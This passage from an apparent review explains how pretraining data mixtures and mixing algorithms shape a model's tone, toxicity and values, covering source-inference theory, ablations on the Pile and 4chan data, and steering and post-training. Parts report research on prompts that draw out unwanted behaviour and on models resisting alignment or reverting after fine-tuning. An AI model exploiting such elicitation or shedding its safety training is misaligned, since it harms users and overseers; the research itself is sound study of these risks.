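The fitted constants apply to one model size and one amount of training. Ye and colleagues combine the formula with separate scaling laws to extend it to larger models, but Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that errors accumulate in the process. The best mixture can also change with the training budget. In their example, code and mathematics speed up learning when the budget is small but add less as it grows, so varied web text may deserve more weight in a long training run.

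*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from model size and the number of training tokens as well as the mixture weights. In one version of its law, the mixture changes only the loss that would remain however large the model and its training became, so the same mixture is best at every scale. In another, the mixture also affects how quickly loss falls as the model or its training grows, so the best mixture can change with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model size, and judges the resulting mixtures by benchmark accuracy. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) minimises a weighted sum of the predicted losses on each domain, typically with equal weights, so that a small domain counts as much as the web.

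### Comparing the methods with equal weights

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods with stratified sampling, which here means weighting every domain equally. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a public dataset, and measured average perplexity across the domains. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

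| Method | How it sets the weights | Beat equal weights on | Worst result against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | tries ten mixtures and keeps the best | 4 of 6 | 0.5 points worse |
| Data mixing laws | fits the formula to ten runs | 4 of 6 | 1.6 points worse |
| Skill-It | measures in advance how training on each domain affects the others | 5 of 6 | 0.6 points worse |
| DoReMi | raises domains with high excess loss | 3 of 6 | 6.9 points worse |
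| DoGE | raises domains whose training updates also help the others | 1 of 6 | 1.8 points worse |
| Aioli | estimates the effects between domains during the final run | 6 of 6 | 0.2 points better |

DoReMi's worst result came on a mixture of Common Crawl, GitHub and Wikipedia, where equal weights gave a perplexity of 41.6. Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the formulas' constants rather than their form. When they fitted the data mixing law to full training runs, it explained about 99% of the variation in loss. But in DoReMi's similar formula, training on a domain lowers the loss on that domain alone, which leaves out, for example, any help that Stack Exchange answers give in predicting GitHub code.

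The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoReMi, which optimises for the worst domain rather than the average. Aioli's advantage was also small. On all seven SlimPajama sources, it lowered perplexity by 0.24 from 26.4, or less than 1%. Calculated weights did far worse when the budget for finding them was tight. With extra steps equal to half a training run, the data mixing law's weights for the seven sources gave a perplexity of 37.7.

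### When small trials mislead

The Allen Institute for AI used such a method for Olmo 3. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how they designed it and test several common assumptions, including how small a proxy model can be. They trained small models and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked at each size. The rank correlation with the larger models was above 0.89 for proxies of 15 million parameters or more, but 0.73 for proxies of one million, the size RegMix uses.

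Liu and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.97 between the ranking they predicted from one-million-parameter models and the actual ranking of larger ones. The difference may come from what each team measured. Liu and colleagues ranked models by their loss on web pages, while Chen, Murray and colleagues used the probability of correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. Tiny models may predict some properties of a large model better than others, so anyone using them to predict tone would need to check separately that they can.

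Most methods also assume a fixed list of domains. The Olmo developers repeatedly added, removed, split and revised datasets, and each change in principle required a new calculation. Their method uses three proxy runs per domain plus three more, or 195 runs for 64 domains. To avoid most of these runs, they keep the ratios among the unaffected domains fixed. Suppose a mixture has 60% web text, 20% books and 20% code, and the developers replace the code. The ratio of web text to books stays at three to one, and the new runs are needed only to determine their combined share of the mixture.

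Over five changes that ended with 64 domains, this shortcut used 74% fewer proxy runs than full recalculation and kept 95% of the improvement. It works less well when the old and new domains affect the same tasks. It can also carry a ratio from early in development into the final mixture.

Repetition causes another error. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repetition Mismatch* that, at the same weight, a longer run repeats a small domain more times. At a weight of 10%, a trial of 16 billion tokens goes through a one-billion-token collection 1.6 times, while a full run of 256 billion tokens goes through it 25.6 times. Earlier research they cite found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes, after which the benefit declines. The short trial therefore makes the small collection look more valuable than it will be in the full run.

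Their remedy is to shrink the collection along with the trial. A trial that uses one-sixteenth of the tokens also uses one-sixteenth of the collection, so the number of passes over it is the same as in the full run. They tested this on mixtures of web pages and WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from highly rated Wikipedia articles. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, an ordinary trial at one-sixteenth of the length gave a web share 85 percentage points away from the best one. Shrinking the datasets as well cut the error to 10 points.

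The adjustment does not always help. With a 30-million-parameter model, the adjusted trial was off by 55 points and the ordinary one by 25. Another option is to run ordinary trials at several lengths and extrapolate the trend. For the largest model, extrapolating from four such trials gave an error of 1.4 points, compared with 10.9 with the adjustment, but the four trials together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

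Chen, Murray and colleagues list six earlier methods, including RegMix and data mixing laws, none of which limits how often data is repeated. DoReMi's objective has no such limit either, and it gave philosophy papers ten times their default weight without accounting for how many exist. *Olmix* adds a limit. Without one, small, carefully chosen collections are the most likely to get the wrong weight, and a developer who wanted to give a model a particular voice would probably rely on them.

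### What each method optimises

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe the general problem as finding the mixture weights that give the best performance, which researchers usually measure as loss on held-out text. The methods differ in which text or tasks they use to measure performance.

| Method or study | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| DoReMi | the largest excess loss on any domain |
| RegMix | loss on general web pages |
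| Data mixing laws | predicted loss on held-out text |
| Aioli | average loss over the domains |
| Olmix | average loss on correct answers to 52 tasks |
| *Repetition Mismatch* | loss on WikiText, biomedical abstracts or both |

The mixing algorithm's objective influences which text a model is trained on. Minimising the loss on web pages favours text that resembles web pages. In Olmo 3, minimising the loss on correct answers in mathematics and code led to the large share of technical topics in its web text.

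None of the survey's static methods, which fix the mixture weights before the main training run, targets a disposition. The methods in the Aioli comparison that adjust the weights during training respond to losses or to gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's parameters. Two teams mention possible social effects but did not test them. Xie and colleagues suggest that focusing on the worst domain may make a model fairer to groups that are rare in the data. Liu and colleagues warn that an optimised mixture could produce biased results for domains it neglects.

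Effects on tone and values are therefore unmeasured by-products of these methods, and they could be substantial. With the 280-million-parameter proxy model, DoReMi cut the share of books by about three-fifths and increased the share of YouTube subtitles twelvefold, which replaced some edited prose with transcribed speech.

### What targeting a disposition would take

The target does not have to be loss. In a regression like RegMix's, a developer could replace y with a toxicity score. Another option is to keep loss as the target and limit the score:

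minimise L(k) subject to s(k) ≤ b

where s(k) is the toxicity score predicted for mixture k and b is the highest acceptable value. The search would work as before. Finding a suitable score is harder.

An algorithm that chooses a mixture for tone would need a score that compares the desired tone with its opposite, such as how much more probable a polite reply is than a rude one to the same message. Some existing methods could already use loss on text with the desired tone. The original version of DoGE, for example, can favour domains that help a model predict a chosen target domain. But lowering the loss on polite text may not make a model more likely to write politely, because the same mixture could also make it better at predicting rude text, just as DoReMi lowered the loss on every domain of the Pile at once.

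A score used to choose the mixture would also have to be stable. A toxicity score based on generated text depends partly on which continuations the model happens to produce, and two models trained on the same mixture can differ by chance. Liu and colleagues left out some benchmarks because the results varied too much. To test for this, a developer could train several models on one mixture with different random starting points. The score is useful only if those models' scores differ less from each other than from the scores of models trained on other mixtures.

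Using small proxy models to choose a mixture for a disposition would require those models to show it already. A proxy of 30 million parameters cannot work through a hard problem, so counting how often it corrects itself would reveal little about reasoning style. Measuring probabilities is more promising. Chen, Murray and colleagues use the probability a model assigns to a correct answer, which can improve before the model can produce that answer itself. A test of reasoning style could compare the probabilities a model assigns to a prose solution and to a short program for the same problem.

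The survey describes an approximation that could make such tests cheap. Researchers train one small model on each domain and average their predictions, using the domain weights:

p(y | x) ≈ k₁p₁(y | x) + … + kₙpₙ(y | x)

where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that the model trained on domain i gives to reply y after prompt x. Suppose a model trained on forums gives a rude reply a probability of 20%, and one trained on books gives it 2%. Raising forums from 10% to 20% of a two-part mixture would then raise the estimate from 3.8% to 5.6%. The approximation applies the same weights to every prompt, however, while a model trained on both sources can often tell from the prompt which kind of text it is continuing. The survey presents it as a way to estimate loss, so its accuracy for dispositions would need a separate test.

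Any difference between base models would also have to persist through post-training. Giving hundreds of proxies the same assistant training would be expensive, and the smallest could not become usable assistants. A developer could instead train larger models on the few mixtures with the highest and lowest predicted scores, give them all the same post-training, and measure them again. If the models no longer differed, the choice of pretraining mixture would have had no effect on that disposition in the finished assistant, at least under that post-training.

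## Why proportions could shape behaviour: the theory

A language model can be idealised as learning how each source writes and inferring from the prompt which source it is continuing. This is more realistic than treating it as an average of separate models' predictions with fixed weights. A perfect predictor of mixed text would make this inference, because the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives each token its true probability of coming next in the mixture. That probability depends on where the text probably came from and how that source tends to continue.

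For a prompt x and a next token y, the prediction is a sum over sources:

p(y | x) = q₁p₁(y | x) + … + qₙpₙ(y | x)

where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability of y in source i. The weight qᵢ is the *posterior probability* of source i, meaning the probability that the text comes from that source given the prompt. Bayes' rule gives it as

qᵢ = kᵢpᵢ(x) / (k₁p₁(x) + … + kₙpₙ(x))

Here pᵢ(x), the *likelihood*, is the probability that source i would produce the prompt. With no prompt, qᵢ is the domain weight kᵢ. As the prompt gets longer, the likelihoods usually move the posterior away from the domain weights.

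### A forum domain at 5% and at 10%

Suppose a developer raises forum text from 5% of the mixture to 10%. A prompt such as "The" may be about equally likely in every source. "Anyone else's landlord doing this?" might be 20 times as likely in forums as in the other sources on average, and a prompt with usernames and a quoted post might be 1,000 times as likely. When forums make up 5% of the mixture, they contribute 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the landlord question and the other sources contribute 0.95, so the posterior probability that the question comes from a forum is 1/1.95, or 51%. The last two columns of the table assume that a reply has a 20% chance of being rude in forums and a 2% chance elsewhere.

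| Prompt | Forum posterior, 5% weight | Forum posterior, 10% weight | Rude reply, 5% weight | Rude reply, 10% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in all sources | 5% | 10% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 times likelier in forums | 51% | 69% | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| 1,000 times likelier in forums | 98% | 99% | 19.7% | 19.8% |

On this account, domain weights should therefore matter most when the prompt gives little evidence of its source. Doubling the forum weight doubles the forum posterior for the uninformative prompt and hardly changes it for the obvious forum thread. In percentage points, the largest change is about 18 points, for a prompt that is roughly 13 times more likely in forums than elsewhere, which suggests a forum but isn't conclusive. The change is also small for prompts that clearly come from another source. If a prompt is 20 times less likely in forums, the posterior rises only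 from 0.3% to 0.6%.

Researchers should therefore test for an effect with short, neutral questions, because prompts that already read like forum insults could draw rude text from both models and hide a difference between them.

Domain weights are also shares of tokens, but what a model learns about how documents begin depends on each domain's share of documents. If forum threads average 500 tokens and other documents 2,000, forums with 5% of the tokens supply about 17% of the documents. A domain of short texts can therefore influence a model's opening words more than its weight suggests.

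### In-context learning and mixtures of behaviour

Two years before DoReMi, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same reasoning to explain how a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their theory, each training document has a hidden *concept* that determines how its text develops. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. The model infers the concept that the examples share and uses it to predict what comes next. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

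Their proof also shows that if the right concept has some starting weight and differs enough from the others, the evidence against every other concept grows exponentially with the number of examples, and the starting weights stop mattering. In the forum example, suppose each line of a pasted thread is three times as likely in forums as elsewhere. After five lines, the likelihood ratio is 243, and the posterior probability of a forum is 93% with the lower starting weight and 96% with the higher one.

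The theory assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly. To see whether real networks come close, Xie and colleagues generated artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. The models made better predictions as prompts contained more and longer examples. They failed when the training text had only one concept or the prompts used concepts absent from training. All five concepts had equal weight, so the experiment did not test how changing the weights affects the model. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, although exact inference should depend little on the order of independent examples.

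Later studies disagree about how closely large models follow Bayesian inference. The survey describes a study in which Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, closely imitated a Bayesian predictor. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a study that found language models are not Bayesian in this way, because they violate the martingale property. This property requires that, when the order of examples carries no information, adding examples sampled from the model's own predictions does not change its later predictions on average. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

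Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the mixture idea to good and bad behaviour. They write a model's output distribution as a weighted sum of components, and offer the sources of the training data as an example of what the components could be. They then combine the components into two groups:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is the worse-behaved group, P₊ is the better-behaved one and α is the total weight of the first. Each sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's expected score without a prompt is then the weighted average of the two groups' scores. If the worse-behaved sources average −0.5 and the others +0.5, raising α from 5% to 10% lowers the expected score from 0.45 to 0.40.

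A prompt changes these weights just as it changes the source posteriors. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the two groups differ enough, some prompt can bring out the unwanted behaviour, no matter how small its starting weight is.

Any distribution can be split into two parts in this way, so the equation alone is not evidence that a real model contains separate components. There is also no natural way to extract the components from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to show the unwanted behaviour and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Their experiments produced dynamics consistent with the theory but could not show that a real model's components correspond to its training sources.

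### Naming the source

Source labels allow a more direct test. If every training document begins with the name of its source, a prompt that begins with a source's name should push that source's posterior close to 100%, whatever its domain weight.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text preceded by such labels, which they called *control codes* and took from the structure of the data. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used CTRL for comparison, reports that it had around 50 codes, and set its sentiment by following the "Reviews" code with a high or low rating. *BOLD* (2021), a dataset for measuring bias in generated text, gives the sources of three other codes: "Wikipedia" stands for English Wikipedia, "Opinion" for a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views, and "Thought" for a Reddit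 forum of passing observations. CTRL can also be used in reverse to estimate which part of the training data a given text most resembles, which is close to computing qᵢ.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text as a label for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Most of their tests used models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text.

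They then asked the model questions without any worked examples and changed only the web address at the start of the prompt. One address belonged to 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and the other to a trivia site.

| Test | 4chan address | No address | Trivia site address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 53.6 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 66.7 | 69.6 | 70.7 |
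| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 41.1 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) | 47.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 |

The parameters are the same in all three columns, so the address changed how the model answered, not what it had learned. When the prompts also contained five worked examples, adding an invented address suited to each test raised the average score across ten tests by only 0.5 points. The source-inference account would predict a smaller effect in this case because the examples already indicate what kind of text is coming, but the addresses and the set of tests also differed.

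The label affected tone as well. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 passages with no prompt and another 4,096 after the Wikipedia address, and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Without a prompt, the idealised model would choose its sources only by their shares of the training text. They also tested an ordinary model trained on the same text without labels. The labelled model given the Wikipedia address produced several-fold less toxic output than the ordinary model given no prompt. The address also made the ordinary model's output less toxic. Any model trained on web pages has probably seen web addresses in the text, so it can treat one as a clue even without training on labels.

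Some results do not fit the idea of a model choosing from a list of sources. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also worked, so the model must draw on the words in an address and not only on pages it has seen from that site. Gao and colleagues also trained a model entirely on labelled text and tested it without labels. In theory, it should have fallen back on the weighted sum of its sources. But it had never had to infer the source from the text alone, and it scored 28.8 on the harder science questions, compared with 42.7 for a model trained without labels.

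These experiments show that a model can keep the styles of different sources distinct and switch between them. But neither the CTRL paper nor Gao and colleagues compared models with different domain weights, so they did not test the prediction in the forum example.

### Shared parameters

The formula treats each source's way of writing as fixed, so changing a weight changes only how often the model writes that way. In a real network, all sources share the same parameters, so training on one changes the predictions for others. This can help, as in DoReMi, where loss fell even on domains that were given less weight.

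Sharing can also make a rare source's patterns less distinct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in a tiny Transformer with a four-dimensional internal state. They trained it on text from three artificial sources with four distinct sequences each, so it had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. Researchers often describe such a pattern, or *feature*, as a direction in the network's internal state. Li and colleagues measured how much each feature's direction overlapped with its nearest neighbour's, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical or opposite ones.

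They then varied how much text one source supplied and trained ten networks on each mixture. When the source supplied little text, its features overlapped strongly with others. As its share grew, the overlap fell towards 0.8, the average for the other features. By analogy, a model trained on very little forum text may not represent a forum's tone separately from, say, informality in general. Adding forum text would then change both how often the model uses that tone and how distinctly it represents the tone. Large models have thousands of dimensions but also far more features, so we cannot tell from the toy network what share of forum text this would take.

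### Shares too small to have an effect

A small domain may have almost no effect until its share of the training data passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They trained models on 32 billion tokens and tested how many of these facts the models could complete.

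Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies. It recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, but its accuracy began to climb above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to 30%, then reached about 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after training sixteen times as long, when it had gone through each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points.

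They explain the jump as competition for limited capacity. A model that minimises its loss will store the biographies only if

k f > (1 − k) g(M)

where k is the biographies' domain weight and f is how often each fact occurs within them. The last term, g(M), is the loss that one more unit of capacity would save on web text in a model of capacity M. Below the threshold, improving the predictions of web text is always the better use of capacity. Larger models have less left to gain on web text, so g(M) falls and the threshold falls with it. The team's fitted curve implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

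How often each fact appears matters, as well as the domain's weight. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the 410-million-parameter model's recall accuracy rose from almost zero to 37%. The same theory suggests that a model could pick up a source's tone at a weight far too small for it to learn the source's facts, because a forum's informal tone runs through most of its posts, while a birth date appears only in one person's biography.

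Gu and colleagues did not test tone or values, and they expect the jump to be less obvious with real data. A source such as Wikipedia mixes common and rare, easy and hard facts, and each fact may have its own threshold. Still, doubling a small domain's weight could have less effect than the source-inference formula predicts if the old and new weights are both below a threshold, or more if the threshold lies between them. A domain could also have no visible effect on a small proxy model but clearly influence a large one.

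### What remains after post-training

The formula describes a base model. Developers usually train an assistant on conversations in a fixed format and use the same format whenever somebody talks to it. That format acts much like a source label and makes the assistant's voice by far the most probable continuation. A pretraining source can still influence that voice through the shared parameters, but its domain weight no longer gives the probability that the assistant will imitate it. Post-training can also narrow the range of outputs the model learned in pretraining, for example when reinforcement learning converges on one answer format.

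Using proxies, Wolf and colleagues roughly estimate that α is between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion for two behaviours in Llama models. This is far below the share of any ordinary training source. After comparing a Llama 2 chat model with its base version, they also tentatively suggest that assistant training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but more distinct from the model's other behaviour.

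Further training may bring back an assistant's pretrained tendencies. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that models have a kind of elasticity, meaning that they are harder to move away from their pretraining behaviour than back towards it, and that they return faster the further post-training has moved them. The paper's theorem concerns a model trained on one large dataset and one small one, then on a little text of a third kind. This last step worsens the fit to each of the first two datasets roughly in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen on the order of 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

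The theorem treats the model as if it compressed all three datasets together, but real training happens in sequence, and recent text can have more influence than its size suggests. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is its assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset.

Their first experiment tested resistance. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each one at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to almost 0.1. But the two directions used different target answers, so part of the gap could exist because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

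In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether models return to their pretraining behaviour. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training scored higher before the opposite training, but their scores fell faster during it and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial fall, which the team interprets as the models approaching their pretraining behaviour. In further tests, the initial fall was faster in larger models and in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had trained on more text.

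Training on negative reviews would make any model more negative, so a fall in the score does not by itself show a return to its pretrained behaviour. But this does not so easily explain why models with more positive training ended up with lower scores. A cleaner test would use further training unrelated to the behaviour, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. Their own experiments varied how much text a model had trained on but not the mix of sources in its pretraining data, and they did not follow a model through the whole of pretraining and alignment.

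Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, cite elasticity as a reason to take pretraining data seriously. They use the term *alignment prior* for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular role. They pretrained models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour, then gave them all the same post-training. The differences between the models shrank but mostly persisted. However, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI systems was the most misaligned before post-training and less misaligned than the model trained on the ordinary mixture afterwards. If models simply resisted post-training, it should have remained the more misaligned of the two. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have made the behaviour easier to target in post-training, much as Li and colleagues found that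 toxic training text can make toxicity easier to remove.

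## Experiments on toxicity and tone

Longpre and colleagues used the Pile to test how much each kind of source contributes to a model's toxicity. They pretrained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole collection and nine others on versions that each lacked one group of sources. This is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed. If the model without books writes less toxic text than the model trained on everything, the cause must be the missing books, the extra weight on the remaining sources, or chance.

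### Removing one domain at a time

The base models continued two sets of prompts without further training. RealToxicityPrompts contains excerpts from web pages, some toxic and some not. The models wrote 25 continuations of each excerpt, and the team counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher on Perspective. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach 45% on this test with only about 2.4% of its continuations being toxic. The other set of prompts mentions groups defined by gender, race or religion, and its result is the average share of toxic continuations out of 50.

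| Domain removed | Share of data | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Combined toxicity change | Question-answering change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 | −6.2 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 | −5.2 | −1.4 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 | −2.1 | −4.8 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | 86.5 | 46.4 | 4.5 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
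| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | 87.6 | 46.3 | 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Legal | 9.0% | 88.2 | 46.1 | 4.7 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 | +4.2 | −0.3 |

The combined change matches, apart from rounding, the average of the percentage changes on the three toxicity tests. Removing books lowered the three results by 1.7%, 4.2% and 13%. The 13% drop, which accounts for about two-thirds of the combined figure, was on the identity prompts, where the rate fell from 4.6% to 4.0%. The 95% confidence intervals for those two rates are ±0.7 and ±0.8 points, so they overlap widely. On the other two tests, removing books changed the result by less than two points.

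Removing OpenWeb had a clearer effect on the non-toxic prompts, but the reason may be unrelated to the model's general tone. OpenWeb consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and the excerpts in RealToxicityPrompts come from an earlier collection of the same kind. Removing OpenWeb therefore took away the training text most like the test prompts, which may have been enough to change the model's continuations.

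Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much identical runs would differ. The five domains with the smallest effects give a rough idea of that variation. Removing any one of them changed the combined score by 1.2 or less, well below the changes for books, OpenWeb and Wikipedia. But all five of the resulting models scored between 46.1 and 47.2 on the non-toxic prompts, slightly above the full model's 45.4. Removing Wikipedia raised the rate on those prompts by about three points compared with the average of these five models, and by about four compared with the full model.

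Even so, Wikipedia's effect is large for its share of the data. If Wikipedia contained no toxic text, removing it would make the training text only 2.1% more toxic on average, yet the rate on non-toxic prompts rose by 8.8%. Some of the web excerpts may lead a model to continue in an encyclopedic style. Wikipedia would then influence those continuations more than its domain weight suggests, which is consistent with the source-inference account. The increase could also be due to chance, since it was measured in a single run.

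The ablated models probably trained on as much text as the model that used the full dataset. The paper gives one training length for its models of this size, 88,064 steps of 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 185 billion tokens in total. If that length applied to every ablation, the models saw the same number of tokens from a smaller pool, and removing one domain increased the share of all the others. Without Common Crawl, for instance, books and OpenWeb would each have gone from 6.9% of training to 9.4%. Both also contain toxic text, so their larger share could explain why removing more than a quarter of the data lowered toxicity so little.

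The ablations provide little evidence about forums, because the Social group is tiny and combines the discussion site Hacker News with emails, chat logs, subtitles and proceedings of the European Parliament. Stack Exchange is in the code and mathematics group.

### Why high-quality text can be toxic

Common Crawl, books and OpenWeb contributed most to toxic writing, but removing any of them did the most damage to question answering and to the models' ability to recognise toxic text.

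In the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores were on average 3.5 times as long as those with low scores, and also higher in quality. Books can be high in both toxicity and quality because they can combine careful editing with strong language. Google's quality classifier compares a document with Wikipedia, books and selected websites, so a published book resembles its positive examples almost regardless of content.

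Neither quality scores nor toxicity scores reliably predict how a model will behave. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4, a large collection of web pages from Common Crawl, before pretraining. Removing either the lowest-quality or the highest-quality pages made the models write more toxic text. High- and low-quality pages had similar toxicity scores, so a change in the amount of toxic text in the training data does not explain either result. Removing toxic pages made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of the text, lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7.

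Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text when pretraining it, and rely on later methods to reduce the toxic text it writes. They did not test whether the differences in toxic writing between their own models would remain after such methods were applied.

A single domain called "books" also combines very different kinds of prose. *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (National Library of Norway, 2025), from a project on the value of copyrighted text for language models, lists separate collections of fiction and non-fiction, and of original and translated books, some with newspapers added. The project trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each.

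Separate fiction and non-fiction collections could help to distinguish the influence of narrative prose from that of factual content, but the non-fiction collection is 2.3 times as large, so a difference between models trained on the two could come from the amount of text as well as the kind. The library calls these collections fine-tuning corpora, which suggests that models were trained on them after their main pretraining, not as part of the original mixture. Training the 17 models took 270,000 GPU-hours, which helps explain why researchers often run such comparisons on smaller models.

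### Adding text from 4chan

Li and colleagues studied how toxic text in pretraining data affects a model through post-training. They started with about 20 billion tokens of C4, which they treated as clean, and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They made six mixtures, with 4chan shares from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on each mixture twice, with different random seeds.

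Unlike the Pile ablations, this design keeps the amount of clean text constant, so adding 4chan posts lengthens training from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. Li and colleagues compared the MMLU scores of models trained on equal numbers of tokens and found little difference in general knowledge. They reported no such comparison for toxicity.

The team measured toxicity on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about 13 groups of people. They used Perspective to rate the continuations and reported toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The base model trained on data with a 10% share of 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean one on both tests. The team then applied several methods to reduce toxicity.

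The simplest method was to instruct the model in the prompt to be respectful and unbiased. Another, *steering*, changes the model's internal state as it writes. Researchers find a direction in that state that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text, then push the state away from the toxic side at every token. Li and colleagues did this at three strengths, on 30 of the model's attention heads. These are the components that combine information from different positions in the text.

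They also tested two standard forms of post-training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example answers. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the copy does. The answer pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection that does not specifically target toxicity.

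| Method | Toxigen, clean model | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean model | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
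| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic with every method. Its advantage on Toxigen was less than two points after supervised fine-tuning and more than 11 after DPO. The clean model's toxicity was about the same after both, so the general preference data seem to have helped only the models that had seen 4chan text.

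The large gap under steering should be interpreted with some caution. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on Toxigen statements to locate toxicity inside the model. If they took their steering directions from the same classifiers, RealToxicityPrompts is the more independent test. The advantage under weak steering was about five points on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 20 on Toxigen.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the loss on web pages to 3.23 for the 4chan model but only to 2.88 for the clean one, so comparing the two at equal strength is somewhat misleading. The 4chan model still does better on Toxigen when the two models' losses are similar. With medium steering, it had a loss of 2.85 and a Toxigen score of 8.2, while the clean model needed strong steering, with a loss of 2.88, to reach 19.8.

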